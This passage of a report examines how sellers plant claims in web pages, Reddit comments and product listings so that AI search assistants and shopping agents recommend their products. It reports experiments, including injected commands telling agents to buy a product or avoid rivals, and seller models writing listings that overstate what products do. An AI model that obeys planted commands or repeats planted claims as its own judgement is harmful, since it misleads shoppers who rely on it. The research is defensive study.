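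How far the results apply to commercial deep-research agents is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on them without publishing false claims. They could examine only the pages that these agents cited. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those by OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may be much less exposed to this attack, or it may read such pages without citing them.

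### Supplements and the moderators' side

Zhang and colleagues ran a further test on medical supplements after learning that moderators were dealing with real attempts to plant claims. They collected 460 questions from Reddit posts about peptides and other compounds, most of which the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved for the uses people discuss. The planted text was written as if by a user who had been disappointed by the compound and had switched to a fictitious one.

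Co-STORM's searches returned the altered text for 99 of the 460 questions, and 46 reports (10% of the total) named the invented compound. One report gave a website's genuine figure for the share of users who had found a drug less effective. It then turned a single planted sentence into a claim that "some" had switched to the invented alternative and got better results.

Exposure was 21.5%, much lower than in the main test, probably because the questions were more varied. It might be lower still for questions from people who don't use Reddit, since the researchers adapted all 460 from posts there. But among the 11 topics in the main test, exposure was close to zero for muscle and weight-loss supplements, probably because health websites fill the search results. A search for an obscure peptide may find mostly forum posts.

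In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* described a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in r/biohackers, a Reddit community for people who experiment with supplements and drugs. The moderators said companies were using the community to get into AI answers, which, along with a surge of interest in peptides, had put serious pressure on the quality of posts.

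One of them later sent an example to 404 Media, which published it in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A user had asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After other people had commented, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, explaining that people kept asking for it. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and deleted the thread. The example shows how a planted post can look like an ordinary request for help, but the moderator's judgement isn't proof that this post was planted, and the example doesn't show that any assistant used the thread.

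Short comments are harder to catch. Zhang told 404 Media that moderators cannot ban people from recommending a good restaurant, and a planted recommendation may read exactly like a real one. Triedman said that assistants effectively rely on the judgement of volunteer moderators and Wikipedia editors, who are under growing strain. Reddit said that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years, and that strategies aimed at chatbots can backfire when users notice them.

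Nobody has measured how long planted comments survive on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues mention an extreme case from Wikipedia, where an editor of the Chinese edition wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade. A comment in a busy community will usually have more readers than an article on an obscure medieval war, but it only needs to stay up until a search engine indexes it.

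### Twenty-seven articles on the live web

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published articles on real sites to test whether a live search engine would index a new post and whether a commercial assistant would use it, which simulations can't show. They chose harmless subjects, deleted their articles afterwards and reported the results to the companies behind all ten assistants tested.

The researchers wrote articles on three topics and published one per topic on each of nine sites, 27 in total. One topic was an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". Another was an invented split keyboard that supposedly reduced wrist pressure by 62.3%. The third was a real debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added findings from a nonexistent report. Each article contained markers, which were distinctive names, phrases or figures that appeared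 nowhere else. If an answer contained a marker, the researchers could trace it to their articles even without a citation.

Over seven days, they collected 1,004 answers from the ten assistants. Of these, 176 (17.5%) cited at least one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker. The table divides the totals by topic, and each topic accounts for roughly a third of the answers.

| Topic | Assistants that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
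|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 66 |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 | 4 |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 | 3 |

The marker counts by topic begin on the day an assistant first cited an article on that topic, so they leave out two of the 75 answers.

Most of the success came from the invented concept. Roughly 40% of all answers about it cited an article, compared with about 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the debate. Relative to citations, the claims also appeared less often in answers about the keyboard. Answers with markers were about half as common as answers with citations for the concept, but only about an eighth as common for the keyboard. An assistant could therefore cite a page about the keyboard and still build its answer from other material.

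The keyboard was as fictitious as the concept, so being new is not enough to get a claim into an answer. The questions probably explain the different results. The researchers asked what the concept was and how it was used, which only their own articles could answer. For the keyboard, they asked about suitability, comparisons and whether to buy, and reviews of real keyboards were also relevant to those questions. Liu and colleagues note that the topics differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

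Planted claims succeeded more often in a follow-up experiment. The researchers invented ten more subjects, including a TV show, a snack shop, a toy and a smart-home device, and published three articles about each. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited an article and 28.8% repeated a marker. Markers appeared in 17% of answers about the smart-home device and 18% of those about the toy, far above the keyboard's rate, so invented products don't always fail. The rate reached 56% for a photography project. Only a scented storage box never appeared, apparently because the assistants misread its name and searched for something else.

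In the main experiment, Doubao, a Chinese assistant from ByteDance, repeated markers in 23 of 35 answers about the invented concept. Perplexity cited the articles in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker. DeepSeek ignored the articles in both experiments. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek sorts its sources into tiers and treats self-publishing accounts without news credentials as high-risk, which may explain this.

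Publishing more articles brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. The researchers put between 1 and 20 articles on a single site for each of six further inventions. The invention with one article got 24 citations in total, and the one with 20 articles got 128, about five times as many. Each invention had a different number of articles, so some of the increase may have come from differences between the inventions.

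Some assistants cited the articles within a day, while others took several days. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after day 11 and kept questioning the assistants until day 15. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept at the end. An assistant may therefore go on repeating a planted claim for days after Reddit's moderators remove it.

### A campaign for $14

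Liu and colleagues also bought the service from a GEO provider for $14, the price of the cheapest option. They first invented a medical-imaging technique and checked that neither the assistants nor ordinary search engines had any information about it. They then approached the provider, posing as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication.

The vendor put 13 posts on five Chinese sites within 28 minutes of payment. The accounts had earlier posts on unrelated commercial subjects, which suggests that the vendor used the same accounts for many clients. An hour after delivery, Doubao cited one of the new posts and repeated several markers that had been absent from its answers before the purchase.

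This is a single purchase from one vendor, and Liu and colleagues report success on only one assistant. The purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often. The task was also easy, because no other page discussed the technique. It would presumably cost more than $14 to get the Brewline into an answer about the best espresso machines.

### Two public demonstrations

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed that planting a false claim can take little effort. He wrote an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that never took place. The article took him 20 minutes, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries were repeating the claim, though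 Anthropic's Claude did not.

A seller can do without a popular site if a search would find no other relevant pages. Germain succeeded with his own site, which gets little traffic, rather than a forum or publishing platform. Liu and colleagues' 40 WordPress articles failed, but they were about real places that other pages also described, whereas nobody else had ranked journalists by hot-dog eating. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's figures for searches on the subject were a flat line.

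Germain repeated the trick with an article about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. The host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for the subject while interviewing him, and Google's summary described the fictional officers. Germain said he had also found commercial examples, including answers about a medical product that drew on a company's fake study. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* lists hair-transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts among the businesses in his report. According to BGR, Google said it was working on the problem and that its AI summaries were 99% free of spam.

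The articles about the Apollo-9, the invented fitness bracelet in China's consumer-rights broadcast the following month, did appear on publishing platforms, where the insider posted them through self-publishing accounts prepared in advance. Huanqiu, which carries the broadcaster's text, reports that the assistant's first answer was based on a single article posted that morning. The assistant still said the bracelet suited older people and health enthusiasts.

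The broadcast also shows that the type of question matters. One article was enough when the insider asked about the Apollo-9 by name, while a request for a general recommendation succeeded after 11 more. The reports describe no earlier attempt at the general request, so it is unclear whether all 11 were needed.

### Why claims without competition succeed

Researchers call a subject with little credible information online a "data void". An assistant is more likely to find a planted page in a void because the search has few other pages to return, so even an obscure site can reach the top results. The assistant is also more likely to use the page, because the other results don't contradict the claim and its training data contains little on the subject.

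An assistant could avoid the problem by saying it found only one unreliable source, but BGR reports that chatbots tend to give a false answer rather than none. The SearchGEO results suggest that some newer models are more careful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed an invented product, though it also rejected some real ones.

Political content provides similar evidence. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) examined why chatbots sometimes cite websites linked to Kremlin disinformation. It found little sign that Russian actors had influenced the models by flooding the web with text. A lack of credible pages on the subject could explain the citations that did appear. The study was small, but it suggests that the absence of good sources can matter more than the volume of bad ones.

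Voids may be more common than the hot-dog example suggests. BGR cites a Google figure that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before. Most of these are probably new wordings of familiar questions, for which plenty of good pages exist. But assistants break broad questions into narrower searches, and a narrow search is more likely to find only one or two relevant pages, even when the user's question was ordinary.

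Few people ask about a subject that no one else has written about, such as the hot-dog champion among journalists, which limits its use to a seller. The important exception is a new product's name. A shopper who sees an advertisement for the Brewline 4 may ask an assistant whether the machine is any good. Until the first independent review appears, the maker may have written every page that the assistant's search can find. The assistant may then present the maker's claims as its own assessment to a shopper who was trying to check them.

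Planting claims is harder on subjects that already have plenty of coverage, but it can still work. In the WARP test, which included dating apps and restaurants, adding a sentence to one recurring page often got an invented name into the report. The page already appeared in the search results, so there was no need to get a new one to rank. Beijing Youth Daily reports that several assistants listed an obscure liquor brand among China's ten best after the brand placed articles on small websites claiming that it outscored Moutai and Wuliangye, two of the country's most famous brands. The newspaper does not say how many articles this took or how often the brand appeared.

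A false claim on a subject with no other coverage can also hold its place against later claims. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that named her the winner of a later contest. The assistant still named Germain. He told Scientific American that this was probably because of the additional coverage of his claim, including his own BBC article saying it was false.

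## Agents that choose and buy from product listings

A shopping agent chooses a product for the user and sometimes buys it. It often works inside one shop, where it compares listings instead of articles and forum threads. The maker of the Brewline 4 supplies its listing's title, description, pictures and any claimed discount. The shop decides where the listing appears and which badges it carries, such as "Overall Pick" or "Sponsored". Ratings and reviews come from customers, though the seller may have invented some.

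Planted text reaches the model more easily in a shop than in a web search, because an agent sees every listing on the page that the shop shows it. People who get only a recommendation can still look at the alternatives before paying, but that last human check may disappear when the agent makes the purchase. A shopper whose agent buys a coffee machine may notice a mistake only when the box arrives, and may never notice that a better machine at the same price was further down the page.

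### What agents can buy without asking

Some commercial agents can now pay without the user approving each purchase. Amazon customers can give Alexa for Shopping permission to buy things for them, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* (Chen, 2026) reports that Google's "Buy for Me" completes a purchase automatically once an item meets the user's conditions on price and brand. A seller's description has little influence when the user has set both the brand and the price. The risk is greater with a request like "buy me a good coffee machine for under $200", because the agent has to choose the product.

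Other ways to pay are being tested. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* reported in November that an agent in Britain had paid for a pizza order directly from a bank account.

Few people seem to use such agents so far. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, about 2,000 times as much. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* refers to millions of Americans who have agents buy things for them. That seems inconsistent with Stripe's figure unless these people spend very little or mostly pay through other companies. Stripe's head of economic research said that the technology was three months old and that its users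 seemed to be coming back.

The customer usually bears the cost of a bad purchase. According to Kiplinger, banks treat an agent's order as authorized by the customer, and American Express is the only card provider that covers an agent's mistakes.

### Bias, deception and command

An agent can buy the Brewline for a bad reason even if every word of the listing is true. It may have a *bias*, a regular tendency to favour products for something that has little to do with quality, such as a place in the top row.

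A *deception* is a false claim that the agent relies on without checking. For example, the listing might show the Brewline marked down from $499 to $149 when nobody ever paid $499. A *command* is an instruction to the agent to buy the Brewline, as in the prompt injections described earlier.

Deception and bias need different remedies. Checking facts, for instance, doesn't correct a bias. The two can also combine, as when a seller uses fake reviews to exploit an agent that gives ratings too much weight.

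### Position, badges and price

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, 2025) measured AI agents' biases in a mock online shop. The agent saw eight products of one type on a single page and named the one it would buy, without opening product pages or reading reviews. One page listed a Boka toothpaste at $35.97, rated 4.5, with a "Sponsored" label, and a Colgate toothpaste at $12.96, rated 4.7, with the shop's "Overall Pick" badge.

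For each trial, the researchers shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave out badges at random. A badge could not owe its effect to better products tending to receive it. They then fitted a standard model of choice to several thousand decisions by each agent:

V = position effect + badge effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product effect

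Pr(agent chooses product i) = e^(V of product i) ÷ sum of e^V over all eight products

V stands for how attractive a listing is to the agent, and the product effect covers whatever stays the same between trials, such as the brand. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to V, which multiplies a product's odds of being picked by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being picked (odds of 1 to 9) would have a 24% chance with the badge (odds of 2.9 to 9).

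The table shows what each change does to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last three rows follow from the published coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
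| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Label warning of low stock | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The low-stock label had no reliable effect on Claude or GPT-4.1, and it made Gemini less likely to choose a product. All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would, and their sensitivity to price was close to published estimates for people. The weight they gave to ratings is more worrying, because a few fake reviews could help a seller more than a large discount. With GPT-4.1, a seller whose rating rose by 0.1 could charge 67% more without losing sales.

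A product's position on the page mattered about as much as the badge for two of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. The increase was only half as large in the top left corner. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price, but for Gemini it offset only a 17% increase.

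At a fixed position, the "Sponsored" label hurt a product's chances of being chosen as much as a price rise of about 9% with Claude, 17% with GPT-4.1 and 13% with Gemini. But advertisers usually get a better position along with the label, so whether an advertisement would pay depends partly on which effect is larger. With Claude or GPT-4.1, the gain from moving up a row would far outweigh the harm from the label, while with Gemini the two would nearly cancel out.

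The position effect persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list. Claude and GPT-4.1 then favoured the first item, and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the effect. When the researchers also told them to put price first, the agents gave more weight to price and less to the "Overall Pick" badge, but some of the position effect remained.

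How much a dishonest seller can exploit these biases depends on who controls each feature. The shop assigns positions and its own badges, so a seller can get them only through the shop's ranking or by paying. The seller sets the price and can influence the rating with fake reviews. The biases may also change with the model. The researchers found that a model update could sharply shift sales among the same eight products, so a listing that suits today's agent may do badly after the next update.

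When Besbes and colleagues later tested different models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview), they again found that sponsored labels hurt a product's chances of being chosen, that the shop's endorsement helped, and that position effects differed between models.

### Rewriting one description

Besbes and colleagues also tested the effect of rewriting a product's description, which every seller can do. They first recorded what each buying agent chose in 200 trials, shuffling the eight products each time. They then randomly picked one product that had sold at least once and gave its listing to a second model, such as GPT-4.1, acting for the seller. This model was also given the page, the product's features and the sales shares of all eight products. It could rewrite only that product's description and was instructed not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers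 then repeated the 200 trials with the same product orders.

| Buying agent | Average change in market share | Examples of large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | Toilet paper +15.4, phone cover +9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | Mousepad +21.8, office lamp +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | Phone cover +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 |

The new description made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product type and agent. The average gains came largely from a minority of cases, and Claude's was only just statistically significant. The phone cover gained a lot with two of the agents, but the other examples of large gains differed between agents, so a seller could not safely assume that wording that works on one agent will work on another.

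If the second model followed its instructions, the experiment measured sensitivity to wording and involved no deception or commands. Not all of that sensitivity is bias, because a better description may mention something the shopper wanted that the old one left out, and an agent should respond to that. The test can't distinguish this kind of response from a preference for certain phrases.

A real seller would not know what share of a given agent's purchases goes to each rival, but could estimate this by running similar trials. It could also keep revising its listing, whereas this test allowed one attempt. The much higher success rates in Jin and colleagues' experiments with Amazon listings came from repeated revision, and from text that could include invented reviews.

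The ban on inventing features was probably important. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) left it out in *Toolflation*, where they had AI agents write listings for real data tools, programs that fetch information from Amazon or Instagram. They told the agents only to get the tool chosen more often. All five models they tried as sellers came to write listings that promised information the tools usually failed to return. The study didn't test consumer products such as coffee machines, but a company that asks a model to improve its sales copy may well give it the same instruction.

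### False claims and commands in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, tested deception and commands in a simulated market. Agents acting for customers searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, received offers and paid. The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants and contractors. The researchers put the deception or commands in the description that a business supplied to the market, and used an honest description as the control.

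Three of the tactics used false claims: fake credentials, made-up popularity and reviews, and alarming stories about rivals. Two others injected commands. The simpler command told agents to choose the business, and the stronger one posed as an emergency notice and told them not to contact its rivals. The researchers counted the payments the manipulating business received.

| Buying model | False claims | Injected commands |
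|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger command, for restaurants |
| GPT-4o | More payments | Often took every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially for fake credentials and popularity | Often took every payment |
| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially for fake credentials and popularity | Often took every payment |

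Among the weaker models, commands did more damage than false claims. The opposite happened in SearchGEO and in Caville and colleagues' experiments, where newer models mostly ignored commands but often accepted invented evidence. One likely reason for the difference is that these models are older. Another is that a boast in a restaurant's own description is weaker evidence than a forged journal or an altered travel guide, so an agent has more reason to discount it.

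The stronger command combined an order with false accusations against the rivals, so an agent that avoided those rivals may have obeyed the order or believed the accusations. The simpler command is therefore a better test of obedience.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the order of search results biased agents' choices. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but Qwen3-4B chose the third business in 57% of the restaurant tests and 67% of the contractor tests. The GPT-4.1 result seems to conflict with the large position effects in the mock shop, which also tested that model, but the tasks were different. The mock shop asked for one choice from a page of eight products, while agents in the simulated market could question several businesses before they paid.

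The order in which offers arrived had a far greater effect. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every kind of manipulation, was among the most biased toward the first offer and took it every time in some tests. Its customers lost nothing if the offers were as alike as the businesses in the position test. In a real market, this bias would favor the business that replied fastest, which need not be the best or cheapest, and a seller could exploit it without writing anything misleading.

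The same habit may explain why the agents made worse purchases when they had more choice. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus its price, counting the value as zero unless the order met every requirement. When the first search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total score fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

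### Buying a fake deal

More recently, *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, November 2026) reported on a test in which nine AI models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and could buy a fake deal. They bought it 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. If the shopping trips were evenly divided among the models, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time.

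This mainly measures deception, since the agents bought something that a check should have ruled out. But the mock-shop experiments showed that agents favour low prices, so some models may have bought the item because it was the cheapest, without giving any weight to the claimed saving. The average also hides the differences between models, which must be large if one of them scored zero.

Claude Opus's score of zero is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model is good at judging discounts. A model that distrusted every bargain would get the same score, and its users would miss the genuine ones. The score also doesn't show that Claude models resist false claims in general, since Caville and colleagues got Claude Sonnet 5 to repeat an invented ranking as fact. If the 684 purchases involved only a few similar deals, they would also be weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar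 trick than such a large number implies.

A claimed discount is hard to check from the listing alone because the seller supplies both the current price and the supposed old one, but the evidence is often available elsewhere. Keepa, a browser extension that Chen describes, shows the price history of products on Amazon, and an agent with access to such data could see whether anyone had ever charged $499 for the Brewline. A product sold only on its maker's website may have no such record.

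In *Cozy sweater cold scam*, an investigation by the security company F-Secure, a researcher asked ChatGPT about a sheep-patterned sweater from a suspicious advertisement. ChatGPT found the shop and reported that the sweater was down from $199 to $59.99 in a retirement sale, with only six left. It mentioned some bad reviews and suggested paying by credit card, but it passed on the discount and the shortage as facts. The researcher could still decide against the sweater, whereas an agent with permission to buy might have ordered it.

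The sweater shop ran its own website, so it had more control than an Amazon seller. Scammers now also use AI to make convincing copies of well-known stores, and CBS News reports that shopping agents often can't tell the copies from the originals. On a copied site, the planted content includes features that a seller normally can't control, because the scammer sets the order of the products, awards the badges and writes the customer ratings.

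## Can one planted text sway many firms' assistants?

A shopper who doubts ChatGPT's advice about the Brewline 4 can put the same question to Gemini or Grok. The second answer is a useful check only if whatever misled the first assistant is unlikely to mislead the other one too. There is an argument that it often will:

1. Many firms' assistants use a small number of backend models and search indexes.
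2. The same planted text therefore reaches many assistants.
3. The assistants respond to it in much the same way.
4. So one planted text can mislead many firms' assistants at once.

One planted text is more likely to sway many firms' assistants if those firms share suppliers, but shared suppliers aren't necessary. Two assistants with no suppliers in common could both find a popular Reddit thread and rely on the same comment in it. Sharing a supplier also doesn't guarantee the same result, because assistants that rent the same model could read different pages and give different answers.

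A single comment in a Reddit thread counts as one text. Nine articles about the Brewline on nine websites are a campaign, even if one person wrote them all in an afternoon. Inventing an award is a method, which a seller can reuse with new words for each product. The distinction matters because a moderator can stop the single comment by deleting it, but removing one article doesn't end a campaign, and removing a whole campaign doesn't prevent a seller from using the same method again.

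### What sharing does to the odds

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a planted comment reaches each of two assistants in 60% of cases, and that an assistant that receives it recommends the Brewline half the time. Each assistant then recommends the machine in 30% of cases. The chance that both do so is:

Pr(both recommend) = Pr(both exposed) × Pr(both recommend, given both exposed)

In this example, a planted comment has a 0.6 chance of reaching each of two assistants and a 0.5 chance of swaying each one it reaches. If the assistants are independent, the chance that it sways both is (0.6 × 0.6) × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.09. If the comment always reaches both or neither, but they respond independently, the chance is 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15. If they also always respond alike, it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

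| What the assistants share | Both recommend it | At least one does | The second does, if the first did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 51% | 30% |
| Exposure | 15% | 45% | 50% |
| Exposure and response | 30% | 30% | 100% |

Sharing leaves the seller's average number of recommendations unchanged, since each assistant still recommends the machine in 30% of cases. But it harms shoppers who look for a second opinion, because the second assistant becomes more likely to repeat the first one's mistake. In every row of the table, an average of three out of ten such assistants would recommend the machine. The chance that all ten do so rises from about 0.0006% to 0.06% with shared exposure, and to 30% if they share everything.

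Real assistants probably fall between these cases. For instance, both may be easy to mislead about restaurants and hard to mislead about phones. If each recommends the planted product 80% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the other half, the average is still 50%. But with shared exposure, both recommend it in 0.6 × (0.64 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 20% of cases, even though neither assistant influences the other. This is a correlated failure, in which several assistants fail on the same question more often than they would by chance.

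### Shared models and indexes

Search is the component that the large assistants most clearly share. Copilot and ChatGPT can both draw on Bing, for example, and developers can buy Google's results through commercial services, as both Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did for their experiments.

The largest assistants share backend models less. Microsoft's assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 when it launched in 2023, but most of the largest assistants now belong to companies that develop their own models. Of the ten assistants that Liu and colleagues tested, at least six come from such companies: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen.

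Smaller products probably share models and indexes much more often. A retailer that wants a shopping assistant will usually rent a model or download an open one, and the open-source assistant OpenClaw can run on models from several companies. Firms disclose little about which model and index produce a given answer, so outsiders can't calculate what share of product recommendations depends on one supplier. The claim that many assistants rely on a few models and indexes is therefore probably true of the many small assistants, but only partly true of the few that most people use.

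### How far their sources overlap

A common way to compare two lists of sources is the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = number of items on both lists ÷ number of different items on the two lists together

The Jaccard index measures how much two lists overlap. It is 0 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Liu and colleagues calculated it for the ten websites that each assistant cited most often in answers to 120 questions. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten sites. Their two lists contained 12 different sites, so the index was 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67, the highest for any pair. DeepSeek and Qwen shared six of their top ten, which gives 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43.

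These pairs were unusual. Across all pairs, the index averaged 0.201 for the top 20 sites, or about seven shared sites, and 0.161 for the top 50, or about 14.

Part of the reason is language, because Chinese and English assistants mostly draw on different parts of the web. Reddit received 572 citations, but from only four of the ten assistants. Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, received 290, all from Baidu's own assistant, Wenxin. Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from Baidu's sites, 13.7 times the share among other assistants. ByteDance's Doubao similarly favored ByteDance's sites. A post on one of these platforms may be cited often by the owner's assistant but reach few others.

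Assistants cite a few sites across these boundaries. All ten assistants cited SMZDM, a Chinese shopping site that lets new accounts post. It received fewer than half as many citations as Reddit, but a seller hoping to reach many assistants with one post might still prefer it.

Two assistants can cite the same sites without citing the same pages. For example, both could cite Reddit every day but never the same thread. But an index of 0.2 is not as low as it looks, because even one assistant's sources change between runs. When Mehri and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question twice, the index for the two answers' websites averaged only about 0.3. That figure is for single questions, though, and a list built from 120 questions should change less between runs.

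Zhang and colleagues compared pages instead of sites. Their three research agents used the same search service and the same model, yet the overlap index for user-generated pages that came up repeatedly was only 0.125 to 0.204. The agents wrote different queries and searched to different depths. STORM retrieved an average of 28 pages per question, while OmniThink retrieved six. So assistants can share a search service and a model and still read largely different pages.

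But the index is low partly because the lists differ in length. STORM had 163 recurring pages and Co-STORM had 54, so the index could not have exceeded 0.33 even if all of Co-STORM's pages had also been on STORM's list. 37 of them were. A seller who picked one of Co-STORM's pages at random would therefore have had a 69% chance of picking one that also recurred for STORM, but only a 30% chance for OmniThink. The attack experiments didn't test whether text planted on one page would sway several agents, because the researchers chose a separate target page for each agent.

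### Did one article reach several assistants?

Eight of the ten assistants cited Liu and colleagues' articles about an invented engineering concept. The nine articles were on nine sites, chosen to suit the different assistants' preferences, so each article might have reached only one assistant. The result therefore doesn't show whether a single text can sway many assistants.

The articles on each of the study's other two topics reached only three assistants, and Wenxin was the only one to cite articles on all three topics during the first week. Qwen cited articles on two topics but none on the invented concept.

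The follow-up experiment is more informative about single texts because it used only three articles for each of ten invented subjects. The number of assistants that cited at least one article ranged from zero to eight, with an average of 4.9. For eight of the ten subjects, four or more assistants cited an article, so at least two of them must have cited the same one. For two subjects, at least three assistants must have cited the same article.

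The clearest case comes from the test of how much the number of articles matters. One invention's only article, on the Chinese portal Sohu, received 24 citations. The researchers asked each of the ten assistants five questions about the invention. If they asked each question once, as their description suggests, no assistant could have cited the article more than five times, so at least five assistants must have cited it. ChatGPT and Qwen cited no articles in this test.

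So one text can reach several firms' assistants when almost nothing else exists on the subject. Doing the same with an article about the best espresso machines would presumably be much harder, because each assistant could base its answer on a different set of magazine tests. And a citation doesn't mean that the assistant repeated the article's claims.

### Giving different models the same pages

When a planted text reaches several assistants, its effect depends on each assistant's backend model. In SearchGEO, endorsement rates for the same planted pages ranged from 0% to 31.4% across models. On its own, this suggests that a seller would have to choose which model to target.

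Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, also gave several models the same pages but got a very different ranking. They collected search results for 225 real products in 15 categories, mostly in Chinese. On the top three pages for each product, they replaced the main brand with an invented one and left the address and the rest of the text unchanged. Twelve models then made recommendations from the results. The fake brand appeared in 13.3% to 73.8% of responses, depending on the model, and in 99% of these cases it was in the list of recommendations.

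| Model | SearchGEO, all attacks | SearchGEO, three pages in false agreement | Luo and Chen, three altered pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 13.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in one test and worst of the three models in the other. The tests differed in language, questions and scoring, and only SearchGEO let the models search again, but the difference in planted text probably explains much of the reversal. Chen and colleagues wrote entire pages, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 often identified as a possible coordinated campaign. Luo and Chen changed only the brand on genuine pages, which left much less to notice. When Luo and Chen instead replaced a page's whole text with an invented review, 11 of the 12 models recommended the fake more often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it less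 often.

A model's score in one test is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a different kind of text, so a shopper who asks the top assistant in a published ranking may not be getting an independent check.

Luo and Chen's results also show that a single piece of false information can mislead models from several firms. The 12 models they tested came from firms including Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. In the dining category, the average rate across these models was 81.7%, so each fake name got into the recommendations of nearly ten models on average (0.817 × 12 = 9.8). For phones and computers, the average was fewer than three. The researchers found that models resisted better in categories where they reliably knew the real brands, which may be why fake restaurants misled more models than fake phone makers did.

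SearchGEO contains similar evidence, although its averages vary widely. The citation chain, in which a review and a forum thread support a forged authority, misled Gemini 3.5 Flash on 33 of 44 questions and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 27. Those counts add up to 60, which is 16 more than the number of questions, so the same planted pages must have misled both models on at least 16 questions.

In these examples, the false claim was on three pages at the top of the results. A single page had much less effect, and its position mattered. When Luo and Chen altered only the first result, the fake appeared in 2% to 27% of answers, depending on the model. When they altered only a lower-ranked result, it appeared in 1% to 4%. Position made little difference in SearchGEO, but that test used three planted pages and one Gemini model. If Luo and Chen's result holds more widely, a page that ranks first for one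 assistant and sixth for another could sway the first assistant and have almost no effect on the second.

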